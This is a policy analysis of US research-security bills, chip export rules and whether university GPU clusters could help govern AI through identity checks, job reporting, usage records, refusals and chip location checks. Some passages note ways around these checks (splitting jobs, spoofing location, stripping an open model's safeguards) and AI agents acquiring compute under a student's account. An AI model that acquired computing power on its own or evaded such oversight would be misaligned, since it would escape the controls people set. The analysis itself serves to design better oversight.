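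The Department of War partly agrees. Its guidance says co-authorship and joint patents are useful for judging a project's risks but "not, on their own, sufficient cause to deny funding". The main disagreement is over whether a partner's presence on a list should be enough to deny it. It probably should be if the partner designs missiles, but for a large civilian university, a review of the project would catch most of the danger with less harm to research, provided that agencies still have the staff to do it.

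### The SAFE Research Act and its successor

Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act would have cut off federal funding for researchers who were affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" or who collaborated with someone who was (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, 2025).

The bill would have barred researchers from federal grants for five years after such a tie ended, unless they cut it within 90 days of the bill's passage. A professor who took six months to leave a joint laboratory could have lost grants even for unrelated work. Agencies could have granted waivers.

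Applicants would also have had to disclose five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Under that wording, the Ohio student would have had to report a summer with family in Shanghai when applying for a grant. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill's ban on a "teaching relationship" contradicted exemptions in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Association of American Medical Colleges called the bill too broad and said it duplicated existing rules.

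Congress left the SAFE Research Act out of the final 2026 defence bill, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies. The final law continues a narrower limit, which restricts Pentagon funding for fundamental research if an individual receives support from an institution on the 1286 list, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*.

Moolenaar tried again in May 2026 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), known as SIRA. It has no five-year penalty. It would bar researchers from using federal money for a research collaboration with any organisation on 14 named government lists or similar lists added later, or with any individual "associated" with such an organisation.

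SIRA's definition of collaboration includes co-authorship, joint supervision of students, and access to software or research infrastructure. A guest account on a campus cluster would count if it formed part of a federally funded project. The bill doesn't specify whether the ban covers every project on a cluster bought with a federal grant, or whether a former student of a listed university is still "associated" with it. The White House science office would write the detailed definitions. Agencies could waive the ban for national security, or for an essential purpose that can't reasonably be achieved any other way.

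The law firm Choate expects the bill to expand current limits significantly because it covers such routine activities (*Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations*, 2026). The bill also departs from the 1985 policy of leaving unclassified fundamental research unrestricted. A plan to publish usually exempts a project's results from export controls, but it would make no difference under SIRA.

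SIRA had not passed by 19 October 2026, when Moolenaar called on Congress to extend the Pentagon's approach to the whole government.

### Which harms have appeared?

The best-established harm is that scientists in the United States with Chinese co-authors have lost federal funding and left research more often. Universities have also ended collaborations under pressure from funders. The chip controls may have contributed to both, but there isn't enough evidence to measure how much.

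The controls may have led researchers to withhold code, hire more cautiously and miss conferences. Broad rules encourage people to avoid anything that might need a lawyer, and Li and colleagues found that scientists changed topics even before they received new grants. Their study didn't measure hiring, code sharing or conference attendance, so it doesn't show how common these reactions are. Universities in Malaysia, Brazil and the other countries that came under chip licensing in November 2026 may also face delays, but the rule is only weeks old.

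The general retreat that Villasenor predicted has not happened. Texas, Florida and Harvard have all bought large numbers of AI chips since the warning. These purchases don't disprove the warning, which was about rules that Congress never passed. If Congress gave BIS power over remote access and BIS used it to cover every foreign student's account, universities would have to choose between getting licenses for those students, separating them from their colleagues and doing less AI research.

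## Could campus clusters serve as a layer of AI governance?

Campus clusters could serve as a limited layer of AI governance for unusually large jobs, provided that cloud companies made similar checks. A university can count the GPU-hours each account uses and close the account, but it can't tell from those records whether a job is dangerous. The misuse most likely on a campus, such as removing an open model's safeguards, also takes too little computing to exceed any sensible size threshold.

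### Why govern AI through computing power?

A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI can track chips more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, because chips are physical objects and the others can be copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes computing power practical to govern. Large AI data centres are detectable, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts. Whoever holds the chips can stop other people from using them, and their output is easy to count in operations. Only a few companies can make them, so a government can apply rules at a handful of points.

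*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed using cloud companies as intermediaries that would check their biggest customers much as banks do. A cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it can estimate how much computing a customer has used without reading any code. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) expanded this into four roles: providers could secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules.

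Access to a campus cluster can be restricted and its use measured as easily as on a commercial cloud, because administrators control the accounts and the scheduler logs every job. But a campus cluster is much harder to detect from outside than a commercial cloud. Four hundred H100s draw about half a megawatt before cooling, which would be hard to pick out on a campus full of laboratories.

The bigger difficulty is that these proposals weren't meant for universities. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. They accepted that much smaller models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but left those to other safeguards. To cover campuses, a government would have to lower the threshold so far that it would also be checking a lot of ordinary research.

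More recent papers assess which checks would work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that providers can already use billing records, while tamper-proof counters inside chips still need years of development. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers only checks that could be introduced in about a year. A university could perform five functions of this kind without waiting for new chips.

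### Verify users

Universities already ask guests for a sponsor and screen some of them against government lists. To serve as a layer of governance, a university would also have to ask who pays the guest, who owns the guest's employer and who will receive the finished model. The answers could expose a false affiliation or a front company. Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced customer checks as moderately effective before a chip sale but useless for monitoring afterwards. Checks on a guest are likewise no use for monitoring what the guest does once the account is open.

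Egan and Heim also wanted to keep out AI systems that try to acquire computing power on their own. Identity checks would stop only some of them, because an AI agent running under a student's account is identified as the student.

Many of the false alarms would come from the warning signs that Egan and Heim suggest: logins from a country of concern, large data transfers to or from it, and senior staff affiliated with its research institutions. These signs might be informative about a start-up renting 10,000 chips, but on a campus they would flag an Ohio student spending the summer in Shanghai, a genomics group exchanging data with Beijing and a professor with a joint appointment in China.

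The checklist also includes nationality, date of birth, home address and a government identification number. If the computing office started using these details to decide who may run a calculation, foreign researchers would have good reason to avoid sensitive topics or the cluster itself.

### Report very large jobs

To report large jobs, a university first has to estimate their size from the scheduler's log and the chips' peak speed. It has to guess what share of that speed each job achieved, and assuming 45% instead of 30% raises the estimate by half.

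Such an estimate would pick out the few projects that use a great deal of computing, but a fluid dynamics simulation can use as many GPU-hours as an AI model. Software can help tell the two apart. According to Ansari, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw and memory traffic. The data came from cooperative users, including those of MIT's Supercloud cluster, and nobody has systematically tested the method on people who disguise their jobs. There are no published false alarm rates for detection from power use alone. Knowing that a job is AI training is also of little help on a cluster bought for AI.

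President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Horizon, the largest academic machine, reaches about a tenth of that at 16-bit precision.

A report would tell officials about a project before the group published it. Sastry and colleagues warn that commercially or strategically important reports could become targets for espionage. A university could limit the damage by reporting only the group, field, purpose and amount of computing, without code or data.

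### Keep usage records

Keeping records takes little effort because the scheduler already creates them. A university would have to keep them for a fixed period and connect each account to a real person, employer and project. Nobody would need to read them routinely. Heim and colleagues distinguish keeping records from reporting them, and argue that in many cases a provider should hold the information and release it only when existing law requires.

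Cluster records could help investigators after misuse, though they wouldn't prevent it. If someone released a dangerous biological model and its files pointed to an Ohio project folder, the log could show which account had trained it and when. These records would also fill a gap, because universities own and run most campus clusters themselves, and cloud companies' records don't cover such machines.

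The records cause few false alarms because nobody acts on them until something has happened, but investigators could blame the wrong person if a laboratory had shared a password. The risk to privacy grows with time. Anyone with a ten-year log of project names could see who had worked on politically sensitive questions, and a later government could demand it. Keeping named records for two years and only totals after that would remove most of the danger, but would make some old cases impossible to investigate.

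### Refuse prohibited uses

A university can refuse a request or stop a running job within seconds. Universities already do this for cryptocurrency mining, which has a recognisable pattern, but most dangerous uses don't have one.

No existing detector is right 95% of the time about both forbidden and permitted jobs, and even one that was would be unfit to stop jobs automatically. If a cluster ran 100,000 jobs a year and ten were forbidden, such a detector would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 5,000 permitted jobs. Staff would have to examine more than 500 flagged jobs for every forbidden one they found.

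The legitimate jobs would include some of the most useful work on AI safety, because researchers have to remove a model's safeguards to find out how easily it can be done.

Refusal therefore endangers academic freedom more than the other four functions do. A university should use it only to enforce specific prohibitions, such as a ban on work for a military intelligence agency, and leave the decision to people who can read the proposal and hear an appeal. "Potentially harmful AI research" would be too broad a category, since it could cover much of a computer science department's work.

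### Confirm where the chips are

A university can check the serial numbers of its chips against its purchase records every year. The risk is probably highest when it gets rid of chips. Old A100s are still controlled, so a campus that sells them to a surplus dealer should find out where they are going.

Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip less than 200 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of a worldwide network of such servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus under $1 million to develop the chip software. NVIDIA is building a version. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March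 2026, would require location checks on exported chips.

Someone could get around the method by taking over one of the trusted servers or by using unusually fast private lines to make a chip look closer than it is. The method would also raise false alarms on campus, because chips in a secure computing area without internet access can't respond to the servers.

Avellar and Grunewald propose asking owners abroad to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. They think the burden would be small because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, for example, replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year, or roughly five. The request would be more of a nuisance for a university in Penang with 16 H100s, because technicians would probably have to shut down an eight-chip server to remove one chip.

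Location checks reveal nothing about anyone's research, so they can't detect misuse by a user. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* (2025), from the think tank IAPS, recommends them partly because they protect privacy.

### Would the 2024 know-your-customer proposal have covered universities?

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would also have required them to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious hacking.

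The proposal covered infrastructure as a service. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, this meant processing, storage or similar resources on which a customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined", even if the service is free. A US provider was any US person offering such a service.

Under that wording, a university looks a lot like a provider, because it is an American organisation, its users run their own programs and free accounts count. Its best defence is that the service must be "offered to a consumer". A university that runs machines for its own staff and students is arguably serving itself, as a company does with its internal servers. This defence is weaker for guests and doesn't work for an outside company that pays for time. The most reasonable reading is that the proposal would have covered guest and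 commercial accounts, but it is doubtful that it would have covered a university's own members.

Few foreign students would have needed checking anyway, because the 2021 executive order behind the identity checks treats anyone in the United States as a US person. The Ohio student was therefore not a foreign customer while on campus, but the co-author in Shanghai was.

BIS received nearly 500 comments, as Friedman reported in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. i2Coalition, in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), argued that providers should be able to rely on what customers certified about their models. That would protect customers' privacy, but it would mainly identify those who certified truthfully. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised BIS in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* to proceed with only identity checks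 for now and to explain what risk the AI reports were meant to address. It accepted that identity checks wouldn't stop all misuse.

None of the main university associations appears to have published a comment on the proposal, perhaps because they didn't think of their members as cloud companies. Their 2025 letter on the Affiliates Rule suggests they would want a clear definition of an adequate check and protection for honest mistakes. Under the proposal, BIS could exempt providers that followed good practice in deterring abuse, and the think tank IST studied how a consortium could qualify. A group of campuses with common account rules would have been an obvious candidate.

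BIS appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the proposal. The AI reports lost their legal basis when Biden's 2023 order ended. The identity checks rest on the 2021 order, which President Trump signed, so BIS could still revive them.

### What the January 2026 rule demands of Chinese buyers

BIS has since written user checks into its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China. An exporter that wants case-by-case review must meet these conditions, among others:

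- No military or weapons user, and no organisation on the Entity List, may have remote access.
- The exporter must send BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures.
- The exporter must list any intended remote customers located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with a parent company there.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to anyone whom the licence doesn't disclose, unless BIS agrees.
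- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security.

The operator of a data centre in Shanghai may therefore have to disclose more about its remote users than a university in Ohio does. This difference makes some sense because the university can quickly close a user's account, but BIS can't recall a chip from Shanghai.

Some of these conditions would transfer easily to a campus. The list of remote customers goes by location and headquarters, so it would include the co-author but not a Chinese citizen working in Ohio. A university could compile it quickly from its guest accounts if it had recorded guests' employers. The condition on weights would do serious harm, because universities could accept it only by giving up open publication of models. If the Ohio student posted a model for anyone to download, it would reach thousands of people not named in any licence.

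The exporter also has to describe the buyer's procedures for these checks, but BIS doesn't specify which documents the buyer must inspect or how often it must repeat the checks. BIS says it will routinely confirm the exporter's certifications, but it has so few enforcement staff that a buyer that has well-written procedures but follows them carelessly might go unnoticed for a long time.

### A guest asks for 400 chips for a month

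Suppose the Ohio university owns 500 H100s. The co-author, whose university in Shanghai isn't on any US government list, asks for 400 of them for 30 days to train a new protein model on biological sequence data. That is 288,000 GPU-hours. At 40% of peak speed, the job would perform:

400 × 9.894 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10^6 ≈ 4.1 × 10^23 operations

| Threshold | Level | The guest's job as a share of it |
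|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 53% |
| US reporting order of 2023, general models (revoked) | 10^26 operations | 0.4% |
| EU AI Act, models presumed to pose systemic risk | 10^25 operations | 4% |
| US reporting order of 2023, biological models (revoked) | 10^23 operations | 410% |

Under present rules, the university needs no export licence, as with the co-author's smaller jobs. It must refuse the job if it knows the work is for a weapons programme or Chinese military intelligence, but no federal rule requires it to ask what the model is for or to tell anyone about the job.

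The queue for computing time would probably stop the guest. The request would take 80% of the cluster for a month, and professors waiting to use the rest would complain long before the export office did. This safeguard is real but accidental, and it weakens whenever a university buys more chips. In Munich, the job would stay below the limit in the remote access rule, but a second guest with a similar request would take the total over it if the rule counts such guests together.

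**Duties above a size threshold.** A new rule could require checks on any project above 10^23 operations, or about 70,000 H100-hours. The co-author's request is four times that, so the university would have to confirm the co-author's employer and funding, ask who would receive the weights, and have a biologist look at the training data. If the data were about rice and the group planned to publish, the university could approve the job and file a short report. If the data were about human viruses, the university would need a much better explanation from the group.

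Such a rule would not affect most users. Of the roughly 200 groups that shared 3 million GPU-hours on Stanford's Marlowe, at most 42 could have used 70,000 each. A threshold of 10^26 operations would be pointless here, because the co-author would have to use the 400 chips for about 20 years to reach it.

The obvious way around the rule is to split the job. Banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers avoided the reports by making smaller transactions until Congress made that a crime. Similarly, five guests with different sponsors could each request 57,600 GPU-hours and stay below the threshold. A university could detect this by adding up requests that involve the same employer and data, but if the requests went to five universities, they would have to share their records to detect it.

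The government could instead have a national body like ACCESS or the NAIRR pilot vet every request of this size. Under their present rules, the NAIRR pilot would turn the co-author away, and ACCESS would require a project leader based in the United States. A single body would also notice if five campuses sent similar requests.

But these programmes allocate only the machines that universities and agencies offer them, so they have no authority over a cluster that the Ohio university bought with its own money. Congress would have to give them that authority, or agencies would have to write it into their grants. Every large project would also have to wait for approval from one office, which would be open to political pressure. In July 2026, NSF used only a letter to announce an end to case-by-case decisions about listed Chinese partners. If NSF ran the vetting, it could close hundreds of clusters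 to a whole group of researchers just as easily.

Of the three designs, duties above a threshold looks like the best, combined with the national body's shared count of large requests so that nobody can split a job between campuses unnoticed. The university would still make the decision, because it can talk to the people involved. None of the designs would detect someone who used 32 chips for an hour to strip the safeguards from an open model.

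### Would refused users simply rent chips elsewhere?

Researchers refused time on a campus cluster would rent chips elsewhere for small jobs, because a few chips cost so little. The co-author's month of computing would cost $864,000 at $3 per chip-hour, which is more than most professors could find, so refusing free time at this scale can stop a project. A well-funded military laboratory could still pay, or spread the job over several cloud companies, as Ansari points out that refused customers can do. Cloud companies told BIS before the 2024 proposal that they normally ask for an email address and a payment method, so a guest whom Ohio turned away might face fewer questions from a cloud company.

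A rule for campuses alone would be a mistake. It would miss users who can pay for computing elsewhere and push legitimate projects towards providers that don't review the science. If the same threshold applied to commercial clouds, the concern about projects moving would be much weaker, though users could still turn to chips in other countries.

### Would the checks discriminate by nationality?

Screening the users of campus clusters could easily lead to discrimination by nationality. Egan and Heim's checklist includes nationality, and several of their warning signs depend on ties to particular countries. According to IAPS, the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act covers any "person subject to the jurisdiction of" China and a few other countries, a phrase that could be read as including Chinese citizens living in the United States. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination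 by national origin in programmes that receive federal money, so a university that used citizenship as a proxy for risk might also be sued.

Supporters of checks can reply that the checks don't need to consider citizenship. The January 2026 rule uses location and headquarters instead, and an employer's power to direct the work is a better indicator of risk than citizenship. A university could ask everyone above the threshold the same questions, including American professors.

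This reply is right about the design of the rule but too optimistic about how people would apply it. Staff who worry about penalties tend to scrutinize people with Chinese names more closely, and scientists with Chinese co-authors have already been leaving research at a higher rate than their peers. A university that introduced checks should publish how many requests it delayed or refused, by nationality, and let an outsider review the refusals. If Chinese researchers working for American employers waited twice as long as their colleagues, the university would know that its neutral questions weren't preventing unequal treatment.

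### What could a campus add that a cloud company can't?

A university has experts who can judge the research run on its cluster. A cloud company can see that a customer used 70,000 GPU-hours for protein modelling, but a university can also ask one of its virologists whether the training data are worrying. This expertise matters most for biology, where even a small model can be dangerous.

The weakness of this argument is that the people who know most about a project are often its co-authors or competitors. Reviewers from another department would help, but they would have to read unpublished plans, and few academics would welcome another committee.

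Universities could make a less controversial contribution by testing the checks themselves. A campus could run known AI jobs, ordinary simulations and deliberately disguised jobs on its own cluster, then publish how often a classifier mislabeled them. Volunteers could supply the workloads, so no one would have to monitor colleagues without their consent. Governments are considering rules that depend on such tools, and the false alarm rates of several of these tools are still unknown.
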